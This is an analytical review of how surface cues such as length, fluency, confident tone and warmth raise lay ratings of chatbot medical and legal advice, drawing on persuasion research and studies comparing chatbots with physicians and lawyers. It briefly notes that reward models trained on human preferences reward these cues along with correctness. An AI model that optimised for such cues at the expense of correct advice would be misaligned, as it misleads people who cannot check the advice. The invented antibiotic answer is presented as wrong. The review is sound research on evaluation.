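# How length, fluency, confident tone and warmth raise lay ratings of chatbot advice

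## Why a lay rating can come apart from correctness

A lay rating of chatbot advice is a score, or a choice between two answers, given by someone without professional training in the relevant field, such as medicine, law or finance. Researchers collect these ratings to compare chatbots with doctors and lawyers, and developers use them to train new models. Advice is correct if it agrees with expert judgement, the law or a verified answer. Correct advice often gets high ratings, but raters also respond to features they can notice without knowing whether the advice is right, such as length, fluency, confident tone and warmth.

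In an invented example, someone who has had a cold for four days asks whether to take some antibiotics left over from last year. One answer reads, "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics do not work on viruses. Rest, drink enough, and see a doctor if you get worse." Another reads, "I'm so sorry, four days of this is miserable, and it's sensible of you to ask. Yes, you should definitely start them today. When a cold lasts this long, your body is struggling to clear the infection, and an antibiotic takes over part of that work so that your immune system can recover. Take them with food, keep warm and get plenty of sleep. You will feel like yourself again within a week."

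Only the short answer is correct, but the long one has features that can make it seem better without improving the advice. It is more than three times as long, which makes it look thorough. It is also fluent, and readers can mistake the ease of following a text (processing fluency) for a sign that the text is true. The words "definitely" and "will" express certainty, which people tend to take for knowledge (the confidence heuristic). The answer is also warm, opening with sympathy and complimenting the person for asking. Its last sentence will probably come true anyway, because most colds clear up in about that time whatever one takes.

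### Advice that the buyer cannot check

So the bad answer may keep its good rating even after someone has acted on it. Economists call goods with this property credence goods. The seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often cannot judge the quality even afterwards. Darby and Karni added this category in 1973 to Nelson's 1970 classification, which sorts goods by when the buyer finds out about their quality. For the other categories, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give petrol as an ordinary good with well-known characteristics, clothes as a search good, which the buyer inspects before buying, and wine as an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, list doctors, lawyers, financial advisors, taxi drivers and car mechanics as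 sellers of credence goods.

The customer can see afterwards whether the problem is still there. If it has gone, the customer cannot tell whether the treatment was the right one or more than the case required, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. For example, someone with a cold who takes antibiotics on a chatbot's advice may feel better on day eight and credit the chatbot, even though antibiotics don't treat colds.

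Being able to judge advice seems to affect the treatment people receive. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians' families may also be healthier or less keen on surgery, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a field experiment that avoids this problem. A patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. A patient who didn't know that treatment was unnecessary would have had little basis for rejecting those recommendations.

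Most of this literature is about fraud, whereas a chatbot earns nothing by recommending antibiotics. The adviser's aims do matter in the theory. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) puts language models in the seller's role and concludes that consumers should expect no undertreatment if they can see that a model's objective is to maximize the combined payoff of buyer and seller, because undertreatment always lowers that total. But this kind of economic model assumes an expert who knows the right treatment and may or may not provide it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explicitly set aside experts who differ in their ability to diagnose, which is the case that matters for chatbots. A customer is no better able to notice a well-meaning adviser's mistake than to notice fraud. Someone who scores an answer on a screen is in a worse position than the customer, because there is no outcome yet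 to judge it by.

### Shortcuts and halos

Two theories of persuasion from around 1980 describe how people form a view of content they cannot check. In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, persuasion takes a central route when people think through the arguments and a peripheral route when they respond to cues such as who is speaking. Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model similarly distinguishes careful, effortful systematic processing from heuristic processing, in which people apply simple rules to whatever is easy to notice.

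*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) is the classic test of the two routes. In the experiment, 145 students at the University of Missouri listened to a speech in favour of a comprehensive exam required for graduation. Half believed the exam might be introduced the following year, when it would affect them, and half believed it would take ten years. The speech made either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones, and both versions were the same length. Some students were told that the speech came from a class at a local high school, and others that it came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor. The quality of the arguments had a larger effect on opinions when students expected the exam soon. The source made a significant difference only when they thought the exam was ten years away.

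Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested cues that somewhat resemble those of a chatbot answer. Students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as that people should sleep much less than eight hours. Students who expected to discuss the topic afterwards changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability had no effect on them. Students who expected to discuss a different topic were influenced by the speaker's likability but not by the number of arguments.

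Petty and colleagues objected that a reader can notice that there are many arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number of arguments may itself have served as a cue, even for the involved students. For chatbot advice, this objection is at least as important as the finding, because it suggests that people who believe they are evaluating an answer's content may partly be judging its length. Chaiken herself later included "argument length equals argument strength" in a list of common heuristics, in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015).

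A real health or money problem may make readers involved, but Chaiken and Ledgerwood say careful reading also requires ability, meaning enough knowledge and time. The Missouri students could tell a good argument about exams from a bad one, but a worried reader who knows no pharmacology cannot tell whether an antibiotic "takes over part of that work", however much the answer matters. In Chaiken and Ledgerwood's account, people put in effort until they are as confident in a judgement as they want to be. An answer that sounds sure may bring readers to that point before they start checking, though this is an inference from the model that these experiments did not test.

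Even careful thinking can lead to a wrong judgment. In the experiment reported in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, readers who took the task seriously could give a clear message more weight than the credibility of its source. When the message was ambiguous, the source's credibility biased how they thought about the arguments. Much medical or legal reasoning is ambiguous in this way to a lay reader.

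Instead of two routes, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a single one, the "unimodel", in which cues and arguments are both evidence from which people draw conclusions. The disagreement matters little for lay ratings, because under either theory a reader who cannot assess the argument will rely on cues such as length and confident tone.

Warmth can also work through the halo effect, the spread of a good impression on one quality to judgements of others. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian teacher. In one he was friendly and respectful towards students, in the other cold and distrustful. On an 8-point scale the students' liking for him averaged 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. That difference is reasonable enough, since he described kinder teaching policies in the warm interview. The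 halo lies in the rest. Most students who saw the warm version found his physical appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His accent split the first group about evenly, while a large majority of the second group found it irritating. To check that he had not simply smiled more when playing the warm teacher, the experimenters showed the films without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between the versions. (A silent film cannot settle the matter for his accent.)

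The students did not notice the effect. Most of those asked said that how much they liked the teacher had not influenced their other ratings. The group that saw the cold teacher thought his looks, manner and accent had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike had lowered their ratings of those traits. If people are this unaware of a halo effect, asking raters why they scored an answer highly is a poor way to find out.

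*When You're Hot, You're Hot!* provides some evidence that an impression of warmth can affect judgements of competence. Students who expected a warm lecturer later judged him a more effective teacher than did students who expected a cold one. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect, where people guess at qualities they know little about, from a strong one, which alters judgements even when people have all the information they need. The weak effect would be enough to influence lay ratings of chatbot advice, since lay readers have little independent information about whether the advice is correct.

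### Valid cues and used cues

Judging by cues is often sensible, provided the cues are valid. In the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, a person cannot see the thing they want to judge, only cues that accompany it more or less reliably. A cue's validity is how well it predicts the thing itself. For example, a banana's colour is a good guide to ripeness, but the sticker on its skin is no guide at all. Researchers have to measure separately how much people use each cue. For chatbot advice, they could use one regression to predict correctness from length, tone and other cues, and another to predict the lay rating from the same cues. Raters do well when the two sets of weights are similar.

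Length can be a valid sign of quality. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, a survey with 224 participants, the AI answer ran to about 290 words and the human answer to about 55. Three physiotherapists judged the AI answer more accurate (median rating "high" against "middle") and far more comprehensive, so someone who knew nothing about physiotherapy would have chosen well by picking the longer text. Many of the survey participants were not clearly lay raters, however, since 37.1% had a degree in a health-related field. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, also reports that AI answers tend to be longer and that evaluators in many cases found them more complete or helpful than physicians' answers.

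How well length and fluency indicate correctness depends on the setting. A long, well-written answer used to take its author time and usually some knowledge, but a language model can produce one just as easily when the content is wrong. Training can weaken the link further if it uses a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, because it then rewards these cues along with the content. Readers used to human writing may still give the cues as much weight as before. Chaiken noted in 1980 that simple rules save effort, but people who rely on them too much will accept some conclusions they would have rejected on inspection and reject some they would have accepted.

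### Rating inflation

Rating inflation is the part of a rating that a surface cue adds when correctness and useful content stay the same. As an equation:

R = a + bQ + Σ gₖXₖ + e

R is the lay rating, a is a constant, Q is correctness, Xₖ is the amount of cue k (for example, length in hundreds of words), and e is everything else that affects the rating. The weight b is the number of rating points that one more point of correctness adds. Each gₖ is the number of points that one more unit of cue k adds at the same level of correctness, and this is the inflation. If a longer answer adds the warning signs that call for a doctor, it deserves the points it gets for them, so an analyst has to count such useful content in Q or give it a separate term.

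Leaving out Q can mislead badly. Suppose that g is 0.2 for length, so that 100 extra words add 0.2 rating points, and that b is 0.5. Suppose also that longer answers in the sample are more often right, and that correctness rises by 0.4 points per 100 words. An analyst who regresses ratings on length alone will find

g + b × 0.4 = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4

rating points per 100 words. Only half of that is inflation. The other half is credit that the longer answers earned by being right. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and it can also hide an effect. If correctness fell by 0.4 per 100 words, the same regression would give 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and the analyst would report that length does nothing in a sample where it props up the worst answers.

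The equation also assumes that a cue raises the ratings of good and bad answers equally, but it may raise those of bad answers more. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students rated an essay more highly when they thought an attractive woman had written it, and the effect was largest when the essay was poor. If the cues in chatbot answers work the same way, an average g understates how much they raise the ratings of wrong answers.

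### Three ways to test for it

The most direct test changes one cue and keeps the content the same. Researchers randomly assign raters to see the same advice with or without a sympathetic opening. Both versions are equally correct, so any difference in ratings comes from the cue. Nisbett and Wilson explain that a correlation between ratings can't establish a halo effect, because pleasant people may really be better looking on average, and ratings of the two would then correlate even if neither influenced the other. Keeping the content fixed is difficult for some cues. Adding "I'm so sorry" doesn't change the medical advice, but it is hard to add 100 words without adding information, and padding that empty may not resemble anything a chatbot would write. Changing "probably" to "definitely" changes the claim, because the degree of certainty is part of it. Even a well-run experiment of this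 type measures only how much people use a cue. Researchers would have to study the answers people actually receive to find out whether the cue is a valid sign of correctness.

A regression that controls for expert-judged correctness uses real answers and can estimate the effects of several cues at once, but it is only as reliable as the expert scores. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's advice on medicines, using three evaluators who differed in experience. They agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha = .943, where 1 is perfect agreement), and nearly always chose the physician's. They agreed poorly on which answers contained factual errors (alpha = .486). One evaluator found errors in 23 of 70 chatbot answers, and another found them in 39.

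This kind of noise in the expert scores leaves part of the bias in the estimate. If, among answers of equal length, half the variation in expert scores reflects real differences in correctness and half is random error, the regression removes only half of the bias. With the numbers above, it gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3 points per 100 words, when the true figure is 0.2. (An alpha of .486 does not translate directly into that half.) Averaging over more experts reduces the noise, but useful content that nobody scored will still show up as an effect of length.

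The remaining approach is to compare the ratings of correct and incorrect answers. This is the most direct way to tell users whether a high rating indicates a correct answer. If wrong answers score as well as right ones, the ratings in that sample are no guide to correctness. But the comparison doesn't show why. Raters may be unable to recognise correctness, or they may recognise it to some extent but score the wrong answers as highly because those are warmer or longer. Higher scores for the right answers don't prove that raters recognise correctness either. Raters who cannot recognise it at all (b = 0) would still score the right answers 0.4 points higher if g were 0.2 and those answers were 200 words longer.

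## Health answers from chatbots and physicians

Most research on how people rate chatbot advice concerns medicine. In much of it, researchers collect patients' online questions and physicians' replies, have a chatbot answer the same questions, and ask raters to score both answers without knowing who wrote them. What researchers can learn about rating inflation from this comparison depends on who rated the answers, whether anyone checked them for correctness, and how else the two sets of answers differed.

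### The Reddit answers

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) is the early landmark study. The researchers randomly selected 195 exchanges from October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers with verified credentials reply. Each exchange included a physician's answer. In December, the researchers put each question to ChatGPT in a fresh session. The chatbot had been released three weeks earlier and ran on GPT-3.5. They removed phrases that would give the chatbot away and showed both answers in random order to three health professionals, who chose the better answer and scored each from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for empathy or bedside manner.

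The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answers to the physicians' in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. The chatbot's answers averaged 4.13 for quality, compared with 3.26 for the physicians', and 3.65 for empathy, compared with 2.15 for the physicians'.

The evaluators worked in fields such as paediatrics, oncology and infectious disease, so none were lay raters. They were also coauthors of the paper, which Ayers and colleagues list among its limitations. They could consider accuracy when judging quality, but they did not assess it separately. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, and a quarter of the physicians' answers were 17 words or shorter.

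To see whether length mattered, Ayers and colleagues looked separately at longer physician answers. Evaluators still preferred the chatbot 71.4% of the time when the physician's answer was above the median length, which implies about 86% for the shorter half, and 62.0% of the time when it was in the longest quarter. The chatbot's lead shrank as physicians wrote more, but longer physician answers presumably also contained more useful information. Even the last comparison did not make the lengths equal, because the longest quarter of physician answers started at around 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's answers had at least 168.

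In one of the few questions the paper prints with scores, someone had run into a metal bar and had a lump on the head, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed the warning signs that call for an emergency room visit. The three evaluators gave the physician's answer a higher average score for quality (4.67 against 4.33), but all of them preferred the chatbot's, which scored higher for empathy (4.67 against 2.33). In another example, about a lingering cough, two of the three preferred the physician's answer even though the chatbot's had scored slightly higher for both quality and empathy. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that even professionals don't choose between answers on the quality of the information alone.

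### The same answers with lay raters

Two years later, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, used 65 of the same questions, with both sets of answers, in a study of adults recruited online in the United States. Each participant read one question and one answer, imagined having asked the question, and rated the answer from 1 to 5 on five scales. Like the professionals, the lay raters gave the chatbot's answers higher scores for empathy, averaging 3.25 against 2.60 for the physicians' answers, but the gap was smaller than in the professionals' ratings.

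The researchers also varied the author label. They told some participants that a physician had written the answer and others that a chatbot had, regardless of who really wrote it. The average ratings were:

| Real author | Stated author | Quality | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 4.19 | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.94 | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 3.22 | 2.58 | 3.12 |
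| Physician | Chatbot | 3.10 | 2.33 | 2.76 |

Trust ratings rose by 0.36 points when the answer was labeled as a physician's and by 0.82 points when the chatbot had written it, and neither effect depended on the other. People therefore trusted physicians more than chatbots, but the label had less than half the effect of the text, so they still gave the chatbot's answers higher trust ratings when both sets of answers were labeled accurately.

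Since only the label changed, the 0.36 points should be its effect alone, but exclusions may have biased the comparison. The researchers recruited 2,484 people and analysed 1,454, leaving out those who failed an attention check, summarised the question badly or could not say who the stated author was. Of those analysed, 978 believed they had read a physician's answer and only 476 a chatbot's. If the exclusions removed different kinds of people from the two groups, part of the 0.36 points could be due to that difference rather than the label.

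To find out how the chatbot's answers differed from the physicians', eleven trained students coded both sets for 13 features on a 3-point scale, without knowing that a chatbot had written any of them. The largest difference was that the physicians' answers seemed more hurried (2.42 against 1.11). The chatbot validated people's feelings more (1.81 against 1.19), gave its answers more structure (2.04 against 1.29) and praised people slightly more often for seeking help (1.26 against 1.09). The two sets contained the same amount of medical jargon, and the physicians used somewhat more directive language.

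The chatbot's answers also differed in substance, with more biomedical information (2.07 against 1.51) and far more encouragement to follow up (2.71 against 1.61). This content deserves credit if it is right, but Ruben and colleagues did not assess whether it was, so their data cannot show how much of the gap in quality ratings is inflation.

They also warn against judging physicians by this result. The Reddit physicians were anonymous volunteers answering strangers in their spare time, and they may write differently to their own patients.

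### Answers that physicians graded

A comparison can reveal much more about rating inflation if researchers first sort the chatbot's answers by correctness. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025) did this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, using answers from GPT-3, a predecessor of the ChatGPT models. They took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, a telemedicine platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, with 3 points for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no". Answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy (56%) and the rest as low accuracy (44%).

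The researchers took 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 doctors' answers from this material. In the main experiment, 96 lay participants each rated ten randomly chosen answers without knowing the source. All scales ran from 1 to 5 except validity, which was a yes-or-no question.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
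| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Easy to understand | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Average length in words | 43.6 | 40.0 | 46.9 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy answers significantly higher than the doctors' for validity, trust and completeness. The low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' on these measures. The paper's title and abstract are based largely on this second result, which is easy to overinterpret.

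A difference is statistically significant if a gap that large would rarely turn up by chance when the true difference is zero. If a difference is not significant, the true difference may be zero, or the study may have been too small to detect it. A rough calculation shows how much room there is here. High-accuracy answers beat the doctors' by 0.41 points on trust, with a p-value of 0.005. A p-value that small corresponds to a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.15 points. If the other comparisons were equally precise, the 95% confidence interval for low-accuracy answers against doctors' is

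0.21 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or about −0.08 to 0.50.

People may trust inaccurate AI answers slightly less than doctors' answers, or up to half a point more. To show that people trust the two equally, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say 0.2 points, and then find that the interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

The comparison between accurate and inaccurate AI answers matters more for rating inflation. Lay raters trusted the accurate answers 0.20 points more, and the same calculation gives an interval from about −0.09 to 0.49. They may therefore have had some ability to tell good answers from bad ones, or none.

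Participants judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid. That is a high rate for answers that physicians had doubts about, whatever the rate for doctors' answers.

But "low accuracy" doesn't always mean wrong. An answer that received three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes" scored 9 and went into the low group. The graders knew they were reading AI output, which seems to have made them harsher. When six other physicians graded AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas physicians who knew the source marked the AI answers much lower. Differences between the two groups of physicians may explain some of that gap. Still, some of the low-accuracy answers might have passed if graders hadn't known the source. GPT-3 also answered each question only once, so the high- and low-accuracy answers dealt with different questions, and some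 questions may attract more trusting ratings.

The study is still valuable because it nearly removes one of the four cues, length. The AI answers were slightly shorter than the doctors', though not significantly, so greater length cannot explain why people rated them at least as highly. Shekar and colleagues also say that their linguistic checks, which also covered sentiment and a standard readability formula, controlled for confounding differences in language. But participants found the AI answers clearly easier to understand, which contradicts that claim.

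The printed examples suggest that the readability formula did not capture flaws in the doctors' writing. Asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the HealthTap doctor replied that it would not, because the trapped air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. The answer is informative but written in clipped medical prose. GPT-3 answered in one smooth sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Another doctor's answer, about taping fingers for football, contains several typos and an unclosed bracket. Readers notice such flaws, but readability formulas don't measure them because they count things like syllables and sentence length.

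Two further experiments looked at the source of the answers. In one, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time but reported fairly high confidence (around 3.9 out of 5). In the other, participants saw a label that credited the answers to a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect overall. The doctor label raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers compared with either of the other labels, but it had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones. Shekar and colleagues suggest that trust rises only when a good source and a good answer coincide. But with only 100 participants divided among three labels, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect on the low-accuracy answers, especially since Ruben and colleagues found that the physician label helped both kinds of text in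 a much larger sample.

### Patients and harmful advice

*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a German study that compared answers from specialist physicians with answers from ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. The 100 questions covered five specialties and came from an online platform where the physicians had answered patients. Sixty-four patients from a hospital and partner practices scored the physicians' and ChatGPT's answers for empathy and for whether the answer would have helped them. Three specialists in each field did the same and also judged correctness and potential harm.

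Patients rated ChatGPT higher than the physicians for empathy (4.18 against 2.70) and usefulness (4.04 against 2.98). In this case, patients who trusted the better-sounding source would apparently have done well on average, since the specialists rated ChatGPT's answers as more correct (4.51 against 3.55) and marked fewer of them as potentially harmful. But the specialists also found ChatGPT much more empathetic, so a halo effect may have influenced their ratings too.

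That no longer held when the researchers compared ChatGPT's answers with each other. Of the 100 answers, 16 were marked as potentially harmful by at least one specialist, mostly because they recommended too much or too little treatment or diagnosis, or left out something the patient should know. The specialists scored these answers lower for correctness (3.84 against 4.62) and usefulness (3.93 against 4.59), but the patients scored them as highly as the rest. Spotting the problem could take specialist knowledge, for example that gallstones larger than three centimetres carry a higher risk of cancer.

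Armbruster and colleagues call it alarming that patients could not recognise the danger, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The patients rated only whether an answer was empathetic and would have helped, not whether it was harmful. In 15 of the 16 cases, only one of the three specialists had objected, so most of the specialists also missed the danger, if there was one. The drop in the specialists' scores could come from the objectors alone. If one of three raters takes off 2.3 points and the others take off nothing, the average falls by almost 0.8, which is about the size of the drop in correctness. The finding of no difference in the patients' ratings also has the same problem as in Shekar's study, since it rests on only 16 harmful answers.

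The two studies have different weaknesses but similar results. In both, lay raters still gave the chatbot's worse answers high ratings, and neither study found clear evidence that they marked those answers down.

### A standard deviation of empathy

By 2026, there were enough studies comparing chatbot and physician answers to pool their results. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* combines empathy ratings from four studies and finds that chatbot answers scored 1.02 standard deviations higher than physicians'. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average chatbot answer would be rated more empathetic than about 85% of physician answers.

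The true figure could be much smaller or larger, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.60. The review attributes 73% of the variation between the studies to real differences rather than chance. Its methods and results sections also list different sets of four studies. One set includes the study by Ayers and colleagues, and the other instead includes a study of inflammatory bowel disease by Yan and colleagues. Yan and colleagues found practically no difference in empathy (3.98 against 3.95), and the estimate rises to about 1.25 without their study.

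The pooled figure mixes professional and lay raters and covers only perceived empathy. Answers rated more empathetic are not always rated better in other ways. A study by He and colleagues, which the review includes, compared answers to questions from autistic patients in China. Evaluators gave ChatGPT the highest empathy scores but found the physicians more useful. They preferred the physicians in 46.9% of cases, ChatGPT in 34.9% and a Chinese chatbot in the rest. Maida and colleagues asked 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis to rate answers from ChatGPT and from neurologists. The patients found ChatGPT slightly more empathetic, by 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, and were about equally satisfied with both.

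### What satisfies caregivers

In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) studied which qualities of a chatbot's answers were associated with satisfaction, without comparing chatbots with physicians. They had GPT-4o answer 40 questions about children's infections in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. In an online survey, 191 caregivers in the United States each rated six of these answers on eight qualities and on overall satisfaction.

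Before seeing any answers, the caregivers said how important each quality was to them. Over 80% gave high importance to accuracy and to credibility, and empathy came last, with nearly half giving it low importance. Their later ratings followed a different order. The researchers estimated how much one extra point on each quality multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction score when the other seven ratings stayed the same:

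| Quality | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 | 1.95–3.27 |
| Thoroughness (depth of detail) | 2.15 | 1.69–2.73 |
| Accuracy, as perceived | 1.81 | 1.38–2.36 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 | 1.43–2.13 |
| Credibility | 1.52 | 1.19–1.94 |
| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 | 1.27–1.72 |
| Clarity | 1.45 | 1.14–1.86 |
| Comprehensiveness (breadth) | 1.05 | 0.82–1.33 |

Style was about as strongly associated with satisfaction as perceived accuracy was, although caregivers had ranked style near the bottom. Odds ratios multiply, so two extra points for empathy (1.48 × 1.48 = 2.19) were associated with a larger gain in satisfaction than one extra point for accuracy. The intervals overlap considerably, so the exact order of the middle rows is uncertain.

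"Accuracy" in this table is the caregiver's own rating of how correct the answer seemed, so the same cues could inflate both it and satisfaction. The same caregiver also gave all nine ratings of an answer within a few minutes, and may have rated it highly on everything simply because they liked it. The odds ratios therefore describe which impressions go together. The analysis would have given better evidence about causes if it had predicted satisfaction from GPT-4o's style, which the researchers controlled, instead of from the caregivers' other ratings.

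In their written comments, the caregivers did not always favor longer or warmer answers. Of 415 negative comments, 120 complained of excessive length, the most common complaint, but 116 complained of too little detail. According to Huang and colleagues, people who asked for more detail often wanted something specific, such as next steps, sources or the reasons for a recommendation. Warmth divided the caregivers more than any other quality. They found an answer too cold in 77 comments and too empathetic in 37. Eighteen people rejected any show of empathy from an AI, and some of them said it made them doubt the information. Caregivers appreciated disclaimers in answers about doses or serious symptoms, but a disclaimer attached to a basic fact could make the whole answer seem less reliable.

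### A patient panel that preferred physicians

The clearest exception to the chatbot's success is a Chinese study, *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers obtained 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists and had GPT-4 respond to the patients' messages. Three oncologists checked both sets of responses for accuracy and safety. Twenty other cancer patients rated them for completeness, trustworthiness and empathy.

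The panel trusted GPT-4 and the oncologists about equally when a patient wanted something explained, such as a symptom or a scan result. For treatment decisions, the panel rated 93.3% of the oncologists' responses as at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 50.7% of GPT-4's. The panel's median empathy score for these decisions was 4 for the oncologists and 2 for GPT-4, but the three oncologists who reviewed the responses judged GPT-4 more empathetic.

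The reviewers found GPT-4 only slightly less accurate than the oncologists on treatment decisions, judging 96.9% of its responses fully accurate, against 98.0% of theirs. That gap of about one percentage point can hardly account for the lay panel trusting the oncologists more by 43 points. The panel was reacting mainly to something other than accuracy, as lay raters elsewhere seem to do when they favour the chatbot.

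Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's long responses made the information patients needed hard to find and left them confused. Another likely reason is that the oncologists already knew many of the patients they were answering. Patients often leave out their treatment history when they message their own doctor, so GPT-4 had less information and could not ask for more. When a woman with a history of breast cancer complained of persistent back pain, it suggested a muscular or skeletal cause, whereas a physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. A reader with cancer may well notice when a response ignores the patient's history, and that would be a judgement about content.

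The panel's workload is also a concern. Two of the twenty unpaid members rated each consultation, so each member read about 426, with two sets of responses for each. After a few dozen, they could probably recognise the chatbot by its style, and Ruben's experiment suggests that this alone would lower their trust. Recognition can't fully explain the lower trust, since the same people trusted GPT-4 as much as the oncologists when it explained things. The ratings also reflect the opinions of only twenty people, however many consultations they rated.

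A chatbot's lead probably also depends on which physicians it is compared with and the conditions they wrote under. Reddit volunteers who typed a couple of sentences to a stranger were easier to beat than oncologists advising patients under their own names. A study with better or less hurried physicians could find no lead.

### One gap, several causes

Suppose that every study had used lay raters and perfect checks of correctness. The comparisons would still not reveal how much each cue contributes. In the terms of the rating equation, the gap between the average chatbot answer and the average physician answer is

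ΔR = bΔQ + g₁ΔX₁ + g₂ΔX₂ + g₃ΔX₃ + g₄ΔX₄

where Δ means chatbot minus physician and the four X terms are length, fluency, confident tone and warmth. Among participants who believed they were reading a physician, Ruben and colleagues found a gap of 0.97 points in rated quality. That is one known number and five unknown terms. Longer answers might account for all of it, or warmth might, or the chatbot's answers might simply have contained more of what patients needed to know.

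More answers of the same kind help separate the cues' effects only if the cues vary independently. ChatGPT's replies to the Reddit questions tended to combine length, order and sympathy in the same replies, while the physicians' tended to be short and hurried. Shekar's GPT-3 answers are useful because they don't follow this pattern in length, but they still differed from the doctors' answers in readability and content.

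The effect of confident tone is the hardest to determine, because it may not favour the chatbot. Certainty was not among the 13 features that Ruben's students coded. The nearest was directive language, which the physicians used more, and the chatbot's printed answers contain many phrases like "it is possible" and "it is difficult to say". If people reward certainty and the physicians sounded more certain, then tone helped the physicians, and the chatbot's other advantages must have been larger than the gap in ratings suggests. Of these studies, only the label experiments changed a single feature while keeping the advice the same, and that feature was the stated author rather than length, fluency, confidence or warmth.

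## Legal and financial advice, and whether people act on what they rate highly

There is less research on legal and financial advice than on medical advice, but some of it is more directly about whether people act on the advice. A high rating for wrong advice does most of its harm when someone follows that advice.

### Lawyers and ChatGPT

For *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues ran three online experiments with 288 people in the UK. With help from legal professionals, they prepared 18 short questions modelled on posts in the Reddit forum r/LegalAdviceUK, six each on traffic, planning and property law. In one, a landlord had told a tenant that a dog was fine but was now threatening eviction over a "no pets" clause. Three lawyers each answered the questions in their own field, and ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered all 18.

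In the first experiment, 100 participants each read nine answers from lawyers and nine from ChatGPT. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Only half saw who had written each answer. The second experiment repeated the hidden-source version with 78 new participants.

| | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
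| Experiment 1, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, people were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice. The gap was 0.55 standard deviations of the participants' individual rating differences in the first experiment and 0.37 in the second. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 71% of participants in the first experiment and 64% in the second gave ChatGPT's answers the higher average rating.

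The preference almost disappeared when the source was shown, mainly because the lawyers' ratings were higher. But the evidence that showing the source changes the preference is weak. The p-value is .04, and the Bayes factor of 1.58 means the data are only about one and a half times as likely if showing the source changes the preference as if it doesn't.

The third experiment tested whether 110 other people could tell the lawyers' answers from ChatGPT's. They did slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59, which means that given one answer of each kind, they would rank the lawyer's as more likely to be a lawyer's 59% of the time. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants in the earlier experiments may have sensed who wrote what and preferred ChatGPT anyway, then rated the lawyers higher when the source was shown because they felt they ought to. But since the third group did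 so poorly, many of the earlier participants may not have been able to tell who wrote the answers.

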